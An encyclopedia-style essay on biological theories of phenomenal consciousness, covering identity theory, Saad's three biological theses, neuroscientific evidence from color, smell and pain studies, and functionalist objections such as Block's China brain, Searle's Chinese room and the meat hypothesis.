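# Biological Theories of Phenomenal Consciousness and the Arguments Against Them

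## What a biological theory of experience claims

Phenomenal consciousness is the felt side of mental life, such as how a throbbing pain hurts, how coffee smells, or how a ripe tomato looks. Philosophers usually describe it with Thomas Nagel's phrase "what it is like" to have an experience. According to a biological theory of phenomenal consciousness, having an experience is, or at least depends on, being in some biological state, which in humans is a state of the brain. Philosophers have argued for versions of this theory since antiquity, and it took its modern shape in three works of the 1950s. Its critics have two main objections. One is that creatures with quite different insides could have the same experiences as we do, which philosophers call multiple realizability. The other is that visual experiences are necessarily about shapes and places outside the head, whereas no brain state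 is necessarily about anything outside the head. The strength of each objection depends on exactly what the theory claims, and self-described biological theorists have not all claimed the same thing.

In the usual example, you look at a ripe tomato against a white background. Later, with no tomato in the room, neuroscientists put your brain back into exactly the same state, and you have a hallucination that matches the earlier experience perfectly. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz uses R for the property you have on both occasions, the property of having an experience with just that character. R is a phenomenal property, as is being in a throbbing pain. You can have R more than once, and other people can have R too. R is a property of you, not of the tomato, which presumably has no experiences. N stands for the neural property that a biological theorist would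 identify with R. Nobody yet knows which property N is, though neuroscientists may one day describe it.

### Sensations and brain processes

In *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, Gozzano and Hill find versions of the theory in Lucretius and Thomas Hobbes, but trace its modern prominence to three publications by U. T. Place in 1956, Herbert Feigl in 1958 and J. J. C. Smart in 1959.

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*, Place tried to show that the theory could not be refuted by logic alone. His opponents reasoned that because "he has a pain but nothing is going on in his brain" is not a contradiction, the pain and the brain process must be two things. Place replied by distinguishing two uses of "is". The word gives a definition in "a square is an equilateral rectangle", but in "his table is an old packing case" it states what the table is made of. The meaning of "table" doesn't imply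 that this table is a packing case, so you have to look to find out, but the table and the packing case are still the same object. He took "consciousness is a process in the brain" to be a statement of the second kind, like "lightning is a motion of electric charges".

Two sets of observations can be correlated without being observations of the same event. The tides vary with the moon's phases, but a record of tide levels is not a record of those phases. Place argued that we treat two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific observations, together with the relevant theory, immediately explain the everyday ones. For example, electric charges moving through the air produce the visual stimulation that leads people to report a flash of lightning. To establish that consciousness is a brain process, then, someone would have to explain what people report about their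 experiences by what happens in their brains.

Smart's *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) identifies sensations with brain processes because this is the simpler theory. Smart observed that a thing can be correlated only with something else, as footprints are with a burglar, so anyone who speaks only of correlations between sensations and brain processes is already counting two things. Sensations distinct from brain processes would need their own basic laws. Those laws would tie sensations to arrangements of perhaps billions of neurons, which would make them unlike any other basic laws we know of. Smart called such sensations "nomological danglers" and did not believe in them. He also conceded that no conceivable experiment could decide between his theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that sensations are non-physical by-products of the brain, so even his own argument for identity over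 mere correlation was not purely empirical.

Smart and Place both warned that identifying an experience with a brain process does not imply that the brain has the colours we experience, though people are still tempted to read the theory that way. When someone has a yellowish-orange after-image, a surgeon will find nothing yellowish-orange in the brain. Smart replied that he was identifying the *experience* of having the after-image with a brain process, and the experience is not orange. Place gave the name "phenomenological fallacy" to the assumption that, when we describe how things look, we are describing objects on a screen inside us. In the tomato example, likewise, identifying R with N does not imply that anything in the skull is red or round.

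Feigl's 1958 essay defended a similar identity for what he called raw feels. He republished it with a postscript in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (Feigl 1967). In the preface to the postscript, he admitted to "second and third thoughts" about the identity theory, though he still found the basic monistic idea scientifically plausible. By then Hilary Putnam's argument from multiple realizability was turning many philosophers toward functionalism, but the identity theory still had adherents. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, lists Christopher Hill, Ned Block, Brian McLaughlin, David Papineau and Thomas Polger among its recent defenders. Polger, in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, listed a few claims that an identity theorist should now accept, and remarked that they were more or less the ones Smart had defended fifty years before.

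### Why a true identity holds in every possible case

Place and Smart both thought the identity was contingent, meaning that it could have failed to hold. Pautz formulates the later version, which Block, McLaughlin and Papineau defend, as a claim of *necessary* identity. This change affects every argument against the theory.

People drank water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it is H2O. They discovered that being water and being H2O are one property, which we can pick out in two ways, rather than two properties that always occur together. Nothing could therefore be water without being H2O. We can picture a world where the clear liquid in the rivers has some other chemical makeup, but that liquid would not be water. The description "the clear liquid in the rivers" applies to different substances in different possible worlds, while "water" always refers to the same substance.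 Saul Kripke, whose 1970 lectures persuaded most philosophers of this, called terms that behave like "water" rigid designators.

The reasoning applies to properties generally, and it is short:

1. R is necessarily identical with R. There is no possible case in which it is some other property.
2. If R is N, then "R" and "N" are two names for one property, and whatever is true of R is true of N.
3. So if R is N, R is necessarily identical with N.

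The argument works only if both names are rigid, and Pautz stipulates as much when he introduces R.

Place and Smart were still right that reflecting on the meaning of "pain" will not reveal a brain process, and that the identity, if there is one, has to be discovered. But they conflated this point with a different one, that the identity might have failed to hold. Smart discussed the objection that he could imagine being turned to stone and still having aches. He answered that he could equally imagine that lightning is not an electrical discharge, although it is. A present-day identity theorist can give the same answer but must also deny that the imagined case is possible.

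The theory is therefore easier to refute than Smart supposed. One possible case of R without N, or of N without R, would be enough, even if the laws of nature rule it out. Philosophers call a case nomically possible if the actual laws permit it and metaphysically possible if it could have obtained under some laws or other. An identity between properties has to hold in every metaphysically possible case.

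### Three theses of decreasing strength

Many people who think that consciousness is tied to biology would not sign up to anything so strong. Saad separates three theses, the first of which he calls biological reductionism:

- **Biological identity theory:** every phenomenal property is identical with a biological property.
- **Biological supervenience:** every experience has a wholly biological base.
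- **Biological requirement:** given our laws of nature, nothing has an experience without having some biological state.

On the biological identity theory, R is N, where N might be, for example, a certain pattern of firing in the visual cortex together with its connections to other regions. Having the tomato experience would then be the same condition as having that neural property, with no further fact involved, just as being water is the same as being H2O.

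Biological supervenience is a claim about the bases of experiences. Saad defines the base of an experience as a physical state that is sufficient for the experience, at least given the laws of nature, and that has no smaller part that is also sufficient. A physicalist and a dualist can both accept biological supervenience without believing that an experience is its base. Suppose they agree that a state N is the base of an experience R and that nothing outside biology is needed. The physicalist may think that R is distinct from N but holds in virtue of it (N *grounds* R), while the dualist may think that R is a fundamental feature of the world and that a law of nature connects it with N.

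The biological requirement is weaker still, because it does not imply that any biological state is enough for an experience. Suppose that having R consists partly in a neural state and partly in that state's relation to the colors and shapes of things in the environment. Light and the surfaces of tomatoes then contribute to the base, so it is not wholly biological, and biological supervenience is false. The biological requirement could still be true, since on this theory nobody has R without the neural state. Saad calls such theories hybrids. He also describes "tethering" views, on which the base of an experience is an abstract pattern of causes and effects, but only a living brain can in fact produce that pattern.

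Dualists can also accept the biological requirement, because it concerns what it takes for an experience to occur, not what an experience is. A dualist holds that experiences are not physical, but she can also hold that the laws of nature attach experiences to neurons and to nothing else. That commits her to biological supervenience and so to the biological requirement. (Smart found these laws too strange to believe in.) Even someone who believes in immaterial souls can accept the requirement if a soul counts as having the biological states of the body with which it interacts, as Saad allows.

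The theses also differ in scope. Suppose that in a world with different laws, an angel with no body could feel exactly the pain you feel when you burn your hand. If this is possible, your pain is not a neural property. A dualist who accepts biological supervenience can accept this possibility, since her claim concerns only what our laws permit. Saad restricts even the biological identity theory to experiences that could occur under our laws, which leaves room for beings in other worlds to have experiences of a different nature. But the restriction does not protect the identity theory from the angel case, because the angel has *your* pain, and a property that is neural under our laws is neural under any laws.

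Saad is interested in whether an artificial system could be conscious. Each of the three theses implies that non-biological machines cannot be conscious under our laws of nature. He recommends debating the biological requirement because it is the weakest claim that rules out consciousness in such machines on purely biological grounds.

### How much of the brain N takes in

A biological theorist who says that R is N must also say something about the size of N. An experience can't be identified with activity in just one small area of the brain. In *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness*, Block (2009) uses the example of MT+, an area of the visual cortex whose cells respond to motion. Activity there can be too weak to affect the subject's choices, or strong enough to influence what the subject does without the subject experiencing motion. In other cases it is a key part of consciously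 seeing something move. Block also notes that nobody thinks a section of visual cortex in a bottle would be conscious.

Pautz therefore distinguishes N from V, a fairly local condition of the visual cortex that a normal person has when and only when she has R. N is V plus whatever else in the brain is needed to make N both necessary and sufficient for R. To find out what else is needed, Block suggests asking what we could remove from your brain while you went on having R.

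Much of what normally accompanies R could be removed without losing it. Direct stimulation of the visual cortex could give you R without your eyes. Links to your body are also unnecessary, since a person with complete locked-in syndrome, who cannot move at all, could still see a tomato. Block cites research in which the basic character of vision survived vast destruction in motor areas and in early sensory areas on both sides of the brain. He tentatively counts two things as necessary: a loop through which later stages of visual processing feed back to earlier ones, and a background of connections between the cortex and the upper brain stem, including the thalamus, that all experiences may share. On this account, N is much larger than V but considerably smaller than the whole brain.

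The size of N affects the objections. If N were as local as V, it might occur in many kinds of creatures, and perhaps even outside any creature, in a bottle. The more of the surrounding organization a theorist includes in N, the fewer creatures will share it with us, and the more often she will have to deny that an animal has exactly our experiences. David Chalmers, in a comment that Saad quotes, argues that any biological theorist should still accept "big" states. He proposes that N contain at least as much internal organization as a functionalist would require, plus the biology.

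### Functionalism and internalism

A functionalist defines a mental state by its causal role: what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. On a crude version, pain is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that makes a creature wince, attend to the injury and want the state to stop. The realizer is the physical mechanism that plays this role, which in humans is neural. If being in pain just is having a state that plays the role, then a creature with a different realizer can be in pain too.

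Functionalist theories of consciousness also come out of neuroscience. On the global workspace theory, a perceptual representation is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to the systems for reporting, reasoning, deciding and remembering. Block counts this theory as functionalist because it doesn't require the signals to be electrochemical, so a silicon computer could do the broadcasting. On his biological view, global broadcasting is an effect of consciousness rather than consciousness itself, and what consciousness is remains a question for neurobiology.

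Internalism about experience is a separate claim from the biological one, though people easily confuse them. An internalist holds that two subjects who are physically identical from the skin or skull inward have the same experiences, whatever their surroundings. A brain in a vat that matched yours exactly would have R when you do. If N is an intrinsic property of the brain, one that any exact copy of the brain must share, then anyone who identifies R with N is an internalist. But an internalist need not identify R with N. Internalism has consequences only for physical duplicates, and a silicon replica of your brain is not one, so an internalist can either accept or deny that it has experiences. Pautz lists Chalmers as an internalist, and Chalmers is a dualist who, as Saad notes, defends a functionalism on which artificial systems could be conscious.

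A functionalist such as David Lewis can agree that two people who are alike from the skin inward share all their experiences. If causal roles start at the sense organs and stop at the muscles, the two people's states have the same causal powers. Lewis must add that the two belong to the same kind of creature, because he classifies a creature's state by the role it typically plays in creatures of that kind. The philosophers who reject internalism outright build the environment into experience. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye, for instance, hold tracking representationalism, on which having R is being in an inner state that certain external properties, such as roundness, would cause in normal conditions.

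The biological identity theory is a minority position among professional philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 include answers from 1,020 philosophers to a question about consciousness. Of these, 33.04% accepted or leaned toward functionalism, 21.96% dualism, 13.33% the identity theory, 7.55% panpsychism (the view that consciousness is found throughout nature, even in its smallest parts) and 4.51% eliminativism (the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist). Respondents could endorse more than one answer, and only 11.47% chose the identity theory alone. The question did not cover the two weaker theses, which some of the dualists may well accept. Another question in the survey gives a rough hint of their support: 26.83% of respondents rejected or leaned against the claim that some future AI systems are conscious, about twice the share that favored the identity theory.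 Some of these respondents presumably think that experience requires biology without accepting the identity theory, though others may have had reasons unrelated to brains.

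## Evidence that experience depends on brain activity

General anesthetics act on the brain and take away all experience, so hardly anyone doubts that our experiences depend on our brains in some way. Dualists accept this too, so biological theorists need evidence of a closer connection. Of the two main arguments for a closer connection, one appeals to what experiences cause and the other to how experiences resemble each other.

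### The causal argument

If you touch a hot stove, the pain makes you pull your hand away. But your hand moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because motor neurons fire, and the neurons fire because of chemical and electrical events around them. Those events seem to be enough to move the hand, which leaves a non-physical pain with nothing to do. Papineau, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, finds this line of thought compelling. Spelled out, it has three premises:

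1. Experiences have physical effects, such as the movement of your hand.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. Philosophers call this the causal closure of the physical.
3. The effects of experiences do not routinely have two separate causes, each of them sufficient.

If all three are true, the pain can't be something additional to the physical cause of the movement, so the pain is physical.

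An epiphenomenalist denies the first premise. She holds that the feeling of pain never makes anyone wince or say "that hurts." Papineau calls this intrinsically implausible, and adds that it is arguably self-stultifying, because the epiphenomenalist's own experiences would have no influence on her belief that she has them. The view doesn't contradict itself, but it implies that if people's brains had been the same and nothing had ever hurt, they would still have written all the same books about pain.

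Someone who denies causal closure can say, as Descartes did, that the mind moves the body. This would mean that some neurons fire when chemistry and electricity alone would not have made them fire. Papineau points out that from Newton's time until the twentieth century, scientists were open to special chemical, magnetic, vital and mental forces. In the middle of the twentieth century, most concluded from a detailed understanding of how neurons work that no mental force was needed. The case for closure is therefore empirical, unlike the older objection that mind and matter are too different to interact. Nobody has traced every cause of even one human decision, so an interactionist can still reject closure, but she is then predicting an effect in the brain that neuroscientists have given us no reason to expect.

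The remaining option is to accept double causation. Every pained movement would then have two causes, the pain and a neural state, each sufficient on its own, like the death of a prisoner hit at the same moment by two bullets that would each have killed him. A dualist can reply that the two causes don't occur together by coincidence, since a law of nature ties each pain to the neural state that accompanies it. Even so, your hand would still move if the neural state occurred without the pain. The dualist can still say that the pain causes the movement, but the pain makes no difference to whether the movement happens, and making that difference is most of what we wanted from a cause.

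### Simplicity, and how scientists establish identities

The causal argument doesn't work against epiphenomenalists, but an identity theorist can still use Smart's appeal to simplicity against them, because epiphenomenalism needs extra basic laws connecting brain states with experiences and identity theory doesn't. In *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, Pautz makes the related point that we can always ask why a law connects a particular neural state with a particular experience, but if the two are identical, there is no connection to explain.

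If we reject the appeal to simplicity altogether, we lose our main reason for denying that lightning and the electrical discharge are two things that a law makes occur together. We deny it largely because the second thing would explain nothing more. A critic of the identity theory does better to accept that simplicity counts and look for evidence that outweighs it. A possible case of the experience without the neural state would be enough.

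Papineau thinks we can establish mind-brain identities in the same way as scientific ones. Nineteenth-century chemists concluded that salt is sodium chloride because they noticed that sodium chloride was present whenever salt was, and that the two shared some of their causes and effects. They did not deduce from physics that sodium chloride would be white and dissolve in water. Suppose we find that people are in pain when and only when certain neurons fire. If the pain is the firing, we can also explain why a trapped nerve causes pain and why aspirin stops it.

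People react differently to the two conclusions, however. No one asks why sodium chloride gives rise to salt, but almost everyone asks why those neurons should give rise to *that* feeling, or to any feeling. Joseph Levine called this the explanatory gap. Most philosophers who work on consciousness think it arises because we can't derive a mind-brain identity from physical facts by reasoning alone. Papineau objects that we can't derive "Cary Grant is Archie Leach" that way either, yet it puzzles nobody. He thinks the gap arises because we find mind-brain identities almost impossible to believe, even when we officially accept them. We still think of the pain and the firing as two things, so we want to know what links them. He may be right about our psychology, but that doesn't show that the pain and the firing are one thing. Anyone who wants to dismiss the puzzlement still needs independent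 grounds for the identity, which have to come from causation and simplicity.

Those grounds also leave open which physical condition an experience is. Tracking representationalists, for example, can accept everything so far, because the surface properties they count as part of the experience of red are physical too.

### Why correlation is not enough

Philosophers often try to refute tracking representationalism with imagined cases, such as a person who detects the same surface properties as you but whose color experiences are inverted relative to yours. Pautz also rejects the theory, but he finds these cases unconvincing because our being able to conceive of such a person doesn't show that she is possible. He thinks the argument against the theory has to be empirical.

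Every difference in experience comes with a difference in the brain. Tracking representationalists expect this too, because a brain needs different inner states to detect different properties, so this fact alone doesn't count against their view. Pautz compares the similarities among experiences with the similarities among the external properties we detect when we have them, and with the similarities among our neural responses. If the external properties fix what our experiences are like, the similarities among experiences should match those among the properties. Pautz argues that they match those among the neural responses much better.

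Suppose you look at a blue surface, then a purple one, then a green one. Your experience of blue is more like your experience of purple than like your experience of green, but the blue surface, if anything, reflects light more as the green one does. Colors also divide into unitary ones, such as a red with no hint of another color, and binary ones, such as orange, which looks both reddish and yellowish. Pautz notes in *A Simple View of Consciousness* that nothing about the surfaces corresponds to this division.

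### Color in area V4

Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, looked for the corresponding similarities in the brain. They scanned five people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The volunteers saw striped discs in eight hues of equal lightness, each for a second and a half. The hues were equally spaced around a circle in a standard color space designed to make equal distances match roughly equal perceived differences. Meanwhile, the volunteers watched a stream of letters at the center of the screen and pressed a button when a white K came just before a black one, so they weren't judging the colors.

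A computer program learned the patterns of brain activity for each color from all the scanning runs but one, then predicted the colors in the remaining run. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the data from all five people combined, the program was right 93% of the time using V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 73% using V4, a later one. When the researchers analyzed each person's data separately, the program's accuracy averaged 56% for V1 and 33% for V4.

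Activity patterns in a brain area can differ for each of eight colors without being more alike for similar colors. To check whether similar colors produced similar patterns, Brouwer and Heeger plotted the patterns along the two dimensions in which they varied most. In V4, the eight colors formed a nearly circular path, with similar colors next to each other. In V1, the points for each color were closer together than in V4, which is why the program did so well there, but neighboring clusters did not always belong to similar colors.

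They also had a model reconstruct a color left out of its training data. Using V1 responses, the model's accuracy dropped from 81% for familiar colors to 45% for new ones, whereas using V4 responses it hardly changed. The V1 response to orange does not lie halfway between the responses to red and yellow, so the model often could not infer the missing color from its neighbors. This gives biological theorists a reason to identify the look of a color with a pattern of activity in V4 rather than in V1.

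The sample was small (five people), and the contrast between V1 and V4 was weaker in each person than in the combined data, though still statistically significant. The similarities came from the standard color space, not from the volunteers' own judgments. The experiment also used colored light from a monitor and did not compare surfaces, so it supports only half of what Pautz needs, and he relies on other work for the mismatch between color experience and reflectance.

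In 2013 the same two researchers found that responses in V4 also cluster into color categories, more strongly while people are sorting colors than while they attend to something else. If the colors look the same during both tasks, V4 patterns reflect more than how the colors look. Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, still considered it unclear how well the neural representation of color in the corresponding region of monkeys matches perceived color. They used recordings from cells there to compare the cells' color preferences with those of simulated neurons.

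### Smell

The mismatch with external properties is easier to see in smell. According to *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*, molecules from five quite different structural classes all smell musky, although their mirror-image forms do not. Other molecules have similar structures but smell different.

Gottfried, Winston and Dolan (2006), in *Dissociable Codes of Odor Quality and Odorant Structure in Human Piriform Cortex*, studied the piriform cortex, which receives signals from the nose by way of the olfactory bulb. People took two sniffs in a row, of odors that could share a quality (lemon-like or vegetable-like) or a chemical group (alcohol or aldehyde). Brain areas tend to respond less to something they have just responded to, so an area that registers the quality of a smell should respond less when the second odor smells like the first, whatever the molecules. The posterior piriform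 cortex did, while the anterior part responded less when the two odors shared a chemical group.

Howard and colleagues (2009), whose experiment Pautz cites, compared whole patterns of fMRI activity with people's ratings of smells. Smells that people rated as more alike produced more similar patterns in the posterior piriform cortex. They found no such match in the anterior piriform cortex, the amygdala or the orbitofrontal cortex. Because the ratings came from the same people who smelled the odors, this result bears more directly on experience than Brouwer and Heeger's does.

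Later studies have added to this result and complicated it. In *The role of piriform associative connections in odor categorization*, Bao, Raguet and colleagues (2016) gave volunteers baclofen, a drug that weakens the inputs that the piriform cortex gets from within the brain. The patterns for odors of the same category became less distinct, though the odors had not changed, so the patterns do not simply copy the chemical signal from the nose. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024) recorded from individual neurons in awake people and found neurons that respond to odors in the piriform cortex, amygdala, hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. This is compatible with the earlier finding about the amygdala, since neurons can respond to smells without responding alike to smells that seem alike. In *Familiarity and concentration-based intensity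 shape spatial patterns of odor-evoked brain activation*, Joshi, Frieling and colleagues (2026) report that the patterns also depend on a smell's familiarity and intensity, not only its quality.

### Pain and Stevens's law

With pain we can compare amounts as well as similarities. The psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers to the strength of their sensations, and proposed that felt intensity follows a power law:

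felt intensity = *k* × (stimulus intensity)^*n*

Here *k* is a constant that depends on the units, and the exponent *n* depends on the kind of stimulus. If *n* is 1, doubling the stimulus doubles the sensation. For electric shock, a commonly quoted exponent is 3.5. Doubling the current then multiplies the felt intensity by 2^3.5, or about 11. Raising the current by only about 22% doubles the felt intensity, since 1.22^3.5 is roughly 2.

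Pautz uses two people, John and Jim, to illustrate the problem for tracking representationalism. John's pain is twice as great as Jim's, but the disturbance in John's body is much less than twice as great (1.22 times, using the exponent for shock). Nothing in the two bodily disturbances has a ratio of two to one. Pautz says that the firing rates in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives touch and pain signals from the body, do have that ratio, because the nervous system amplifies the signal on its way to the cortex. The numbers people assign may not measure how much they feel, but even without exact ratios, the pain seems to grow much faster than its cause.

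Pautz cites Coghill and colleagues (1999) on the brain activity related to pain intensity. They found such activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, on the side opposite the stimulus, but also in many other places, including areas involved in movement. They concluded that the brain processes pain intensity in a widely distributed way, on both sides. As they noted, this could explain why people with extensive damage to the cortex can still feel how intense a pain is. So if a biological theorist wants to identify a pain's intensity with a neural property, firing in one area of the cortex looks like a poor candidate.

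More recent brain-imaging results on this point conflict. *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* found that when heat was applied to people's skin, activity in the insula, the somatosensory cortex and several other regions rose with their ratings of pain. *Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain* found that the primary somatosensory cortex was less active on both sides during high heat than during low heat, while the anterior insula and the thalamus were more active. This doesn't refute Pautz's claim about firing rates, because fMRI doesn't measure them. In monkeys, for instance, the primary somatosensory cortex has few neurons that respond to painful stimuli, but the responses of those neurons parallel human reports of pain.

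A different kind of result is more awkward for him. *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity* describes an experiment in which 73 people were exposed to the same intense cold. Some reported no pain and others a good deal. The cold changed activity in many brain areas, but the researchers found no relation between those changes and how much pain each person reported. They found none with heat either. Two people who feel the same pain may rate it differently, and fMRI may miss the neural differences that matter. Still, pain seems to match brain activity better when we compare one person's pains with each other than when we compare different people's, as we do with John and Jim.

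### Mabel and Maxwell

Even if experiences match neural responses in humans, we can't yet infer what would happen to experience if the neural responses varied while the external property stayed the same. Actual cases of variation are little help, because the perceivers may be detecting different properties. When one person sees a chip as pure blue and another sees it as greenish blue, a tracking representationalist can say that their visual systems detect slightly different ranges of surface properties, and that the chip has both. Pigeons have different receptors from ours, so they detect other properties still. Pautz therefore invents a case in which the neural responses differ but the properties detected are exactly the same.

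Mabel and Maxwell belong to two species that evolved on separate continents. By chance the species have identical light receptors, so when Mabel and Maxwell look at a certain fruit, they detect the same reflectance property, which Pautz calls *r*. But the fruit is an important food only for Maxwell's species, and the two species evolved different wiring behind the receptors. In Mabel, *r* produces the sort of neural processing that in us might go with a vivid, pure red. In Maxwell, it produces the sort that might go with a dull reddish yellow. Mabel easily picks the fruit out from the leaves, while Maxwell has trouble. (The argument works equally well with the names swapped, which is the arrangement you would expect from evolution.) They also sort objects differently. Two objects that produce similar neural states in Maxwell may produce very different ones in Mabel.

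Neither of them is making a mistake, since both visual systems work as they evolved to. So both detect *r* in conditions that are normal for them, and tracking representationalism implies that they have the same color experience. Pautz's argument requires only one possible case of this kind in which their experiences differ, and he thinks there is at least one.

He gives two reasons to think that Mabel and Maxwell have different experiences. First, if one quantity correlates well with a second and badly with a third, a difference in the second alone gives us some reason to expect a difference in the first. Experiences correlate well with neural responses and badly with reflectances, and Mabel and Maxwell differ only in their neural responses. Second, they sort and recognize things differently, and we can suppose that these differences are innate and hold throughout the two species. If Mabel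 and Maxwell had the same experiences but different beliefs and desires about what they see, we would have no explanation of why their beliefs and desires differ so systematically.

The principle gives only some reason to accept the conclusion, as Pautz says, and we have to extend it from humans to creatures with other brains. The argument is therefore only as strong as the correlations, which are more convincing for color and smell than for pain. Defenders of the tracking theory have replies to this evidence, but they cannot treat Mabel and Maxwell as another pair of perceivers who detect slightly different colors.

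If Mabel and Maxwell do have different experiences, an identity theorist can easily explain the difference, because on this view experiences are neural states, and their neural states differ. But the case does not establish internalism, let alone the identity theory. A hybrid theory, on which both the brain and the environment contribute to the experience, can explain the difference just as well. Pautz remains neutral on internalism when he presents the case.

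The evidence is also limited to experiences of colors, smells, tastes, pains and sounds, whose felt similarities do not match similarities in the physical properties we detect. Researchers have not yet found a comparable mismatch for shape. Pautz suggests that once we accept that the brain alone determines our experiences of color and smell, the simplest view is that it also determines our experiences of shape. Externalists instead start from shape, where it seems natural to explain the experience by contact with round and square things, and extend that explanation to color.

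But Mabel and Maxwell also differ in what their states cause them to do. The state that *r* produces in Mabel leads her to pick out the fruit quickly and to group it with certain other things, while Maxwell's state leads him to do neither. A functionalist can therefore say that their experiences differ because their states play different causal roles, and that the neural differences matter only because they produce these differences in role. She can explain the human studies the same way, since colors that produce similar patterns in V4 are also colors that people group together and mix up, and a stronger pain holds our attention more firmly than a weak one. She can also accept the causal argument and say that your pain is physical because a physical mechanism plays the role of pain in you, though she then has to show that the role itself, and not only the mechanism, helps to move your hand.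 Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either, since identifying an experience with a causal role also removes the extra laws that Smart disliked. In human beings the neural property and the role occur together, so to find out which of them is the experience, we would need to consider creatures that have one without the other.

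## Reasons to think biological material matters, and not only function

### The population of China

In 1978 Ned Block described a case in which the functional role is present without the neural property. An artificial body that looks like yours has a radio in place of a brain, and the radio links it to the people of China, about a billion in all. Each person follows a simple rule, such as "when this light comes on and the satellites show the letter G, press that button." The letters are visible to everyone and indicate the state of the whole system. Together, these people take in signals from the body's sense organs, pass messages to one another, and send back instructions that move its limbs. Block says that this system could be functionally equivalent to you for a short time, perhaps an hour (quoted in Pautz and Stoljar, *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*).

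If you have a headache during that hour, the system has a state that plays the same role as your headache, so a functionalist seems committed to saying that the system has one too. The headache would belong to the whole that the citizens and the body make up, not to any individual citizen. Block thought there was "prima facie doubt" that this whole has any experiences.

If Block's doubt is correct, the right functional organization is not enough for experience. But the case doesn't establish what else experience requires. It doesn't show that experience requires living tissue, since the system contains a billion living brains. An identity theorist can say that the system lacks N, because people with radios don't form a visual cortex connected to a thalamus. Someone who expects a compact silicon brain to have experiences could share the doubt for a different reason, perhaps because the citizens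 affect one another only through messages they choose to send.

Some functionalists deny that the system could match you. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, far more than there are people in China, and neurons fire much faster than people can press buttons. But anyone who defines pain by its role has to consider every possible system with that role, including one with more people who press buttons faster.

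Putnam had already proposed that nothing that feels pain can have parts capable of feeling pain, which would exclude the Chinese system. Block objected by imagining tiny creatures that build vehicles that behave exactly like elementary particles. Over the years, as you eat and breathe, these vehicles replace the ordinary matter in your body. You would notice nothing and would presumably go on having experiences, even though you would now have conscious parts.

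A functionalist can also accept that the system has a headache. This sounds absurd, but so does the idea that a kilogram and a half of wet cells can have one. Block replied that we know brains can have headaches because we have brains and headaches, whereas we know nothing comparable about the Chinese system. That should persuade someone who has no view yet. But a functionalist thinks she has independent arguments that a headache is a functional state, and these let her set her doubt aside. Block's case therefore makes functionalism harder to believe but doesn't refute it.

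### Searle on the brain's causal powers

In an example John Searle published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives questions written in Chinese, and answers them by following English instructions for matching symbols with other symbols. His answers could pass for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because the man runs the whole program and doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Functionalists usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the instructions and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Functionalists can respond that the man's head would then contain a second system, whose understanding he doesn't share.

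The Chinese room argument is about understanding, but you can have an experience such as a headache without understanding anything. Searle therefore needed a more general claim to reach a conclusion about experience. He held that brains cause consciousness through the particular powers of neurons, just as stomachs digest food through their particular chemistry, and a computer model of a stomach does not digest food. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, describes Searle's original "biological naturalism" as the claim that conscious states are higher-level, irreducible properties of lower-level neurobiological states. Searle differs from the identity theorists in calling these states irreducible. He also allowed that something made of other materials could be conscious if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, so he left open whether consciousness requires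 biological material.

Searle never said which powers he meant, and this weakens his position. Neurons can make other neurons fire, but they can also burn glucose. A functionalist will say that only the power to affect other neurons matters, and that silicon parts could affect one another in the same pattern. To answer this argument, a biological theorist has to name a power that matters to experience and that the silicon parts would lack.

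### Roles, realizers and the chemistry of synapses

Block looks for such a power in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026). He begins with the difference between a role and its realizer, which he illustrates with fragility. Something is fragile if it tends to break when you hit it. Glass breaks easily because its molecules are disordered, and cast iron because it contains tiny cracks. The same role has a different realizer in each material. Computational functionalists think consciousness is like fragility, in that anything with the right causal pattern has it. On what Block calls the meat hypothesis, the mechanism that carries out the pattern matters too.

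Block objects that proponents of the leading scientific theories ignore the meat hypothesis, though he doesn't claim to have established it. Global workspace theorists explain consciousness by the broadcasting of information, and higher-order theorists by a mental state that represents another mental state. Proponents of integrated information theory explain it by how strongly the parts of a system constrain one another. According to Block, all three groups assume without argument that the material doesn't matter.

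Block calls the mechanisms that interest him subcomputational. For example, when one neuron inhibits another, a signal from the first cell makes the second less likely to fire, and we can describe this as a step in a computation. At a chemical synapse, the first cell does this by releasing molecules that drift across a narrow gap and open channels in the second cell, which let charged atoms (ions) through. A critic can object that the molecules and channels are computing too. Block replies that if we keep looking at lower levels, we eventually reach something that isn't a computation, unless the physical world consists of information even at its lowest level.

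Block's evidence comes from evolution. Biologists have long disagreed about whether comb jellies or sponges were the first to branch off from all other animals, and genetic evidence published in *Nature* in 2023 favors comb jellies. Sponges have no nervous system, while comb jellies have one that, in Block's account, is almost purely electrical, with chemical synapses only where it meets the senses. Every animal seriously considered a candidate for consciousness, from insects to mammals, has an electrochemical nervous system. Block takes this to suggest that electrochemical processing may make something possible that purely electrical processing does not.

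That something could simply be better computation. Chemical synapses let neurons inhibit one another and let animals learn, and an animal that learns well can behave in complicated ways whether or not it has experiences. Block considers this possibility himself and, according to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, admits that some electrical synapses inhibit too, although in living brains learning does seem to need chemical ones. The evolutionary evidence is also weaker than the number of species suggests. Insects and mammals inherited electrochemical signaling from a common ancestor, along with much else that comb jellies lack, so they are closer to one independent case than to a million.

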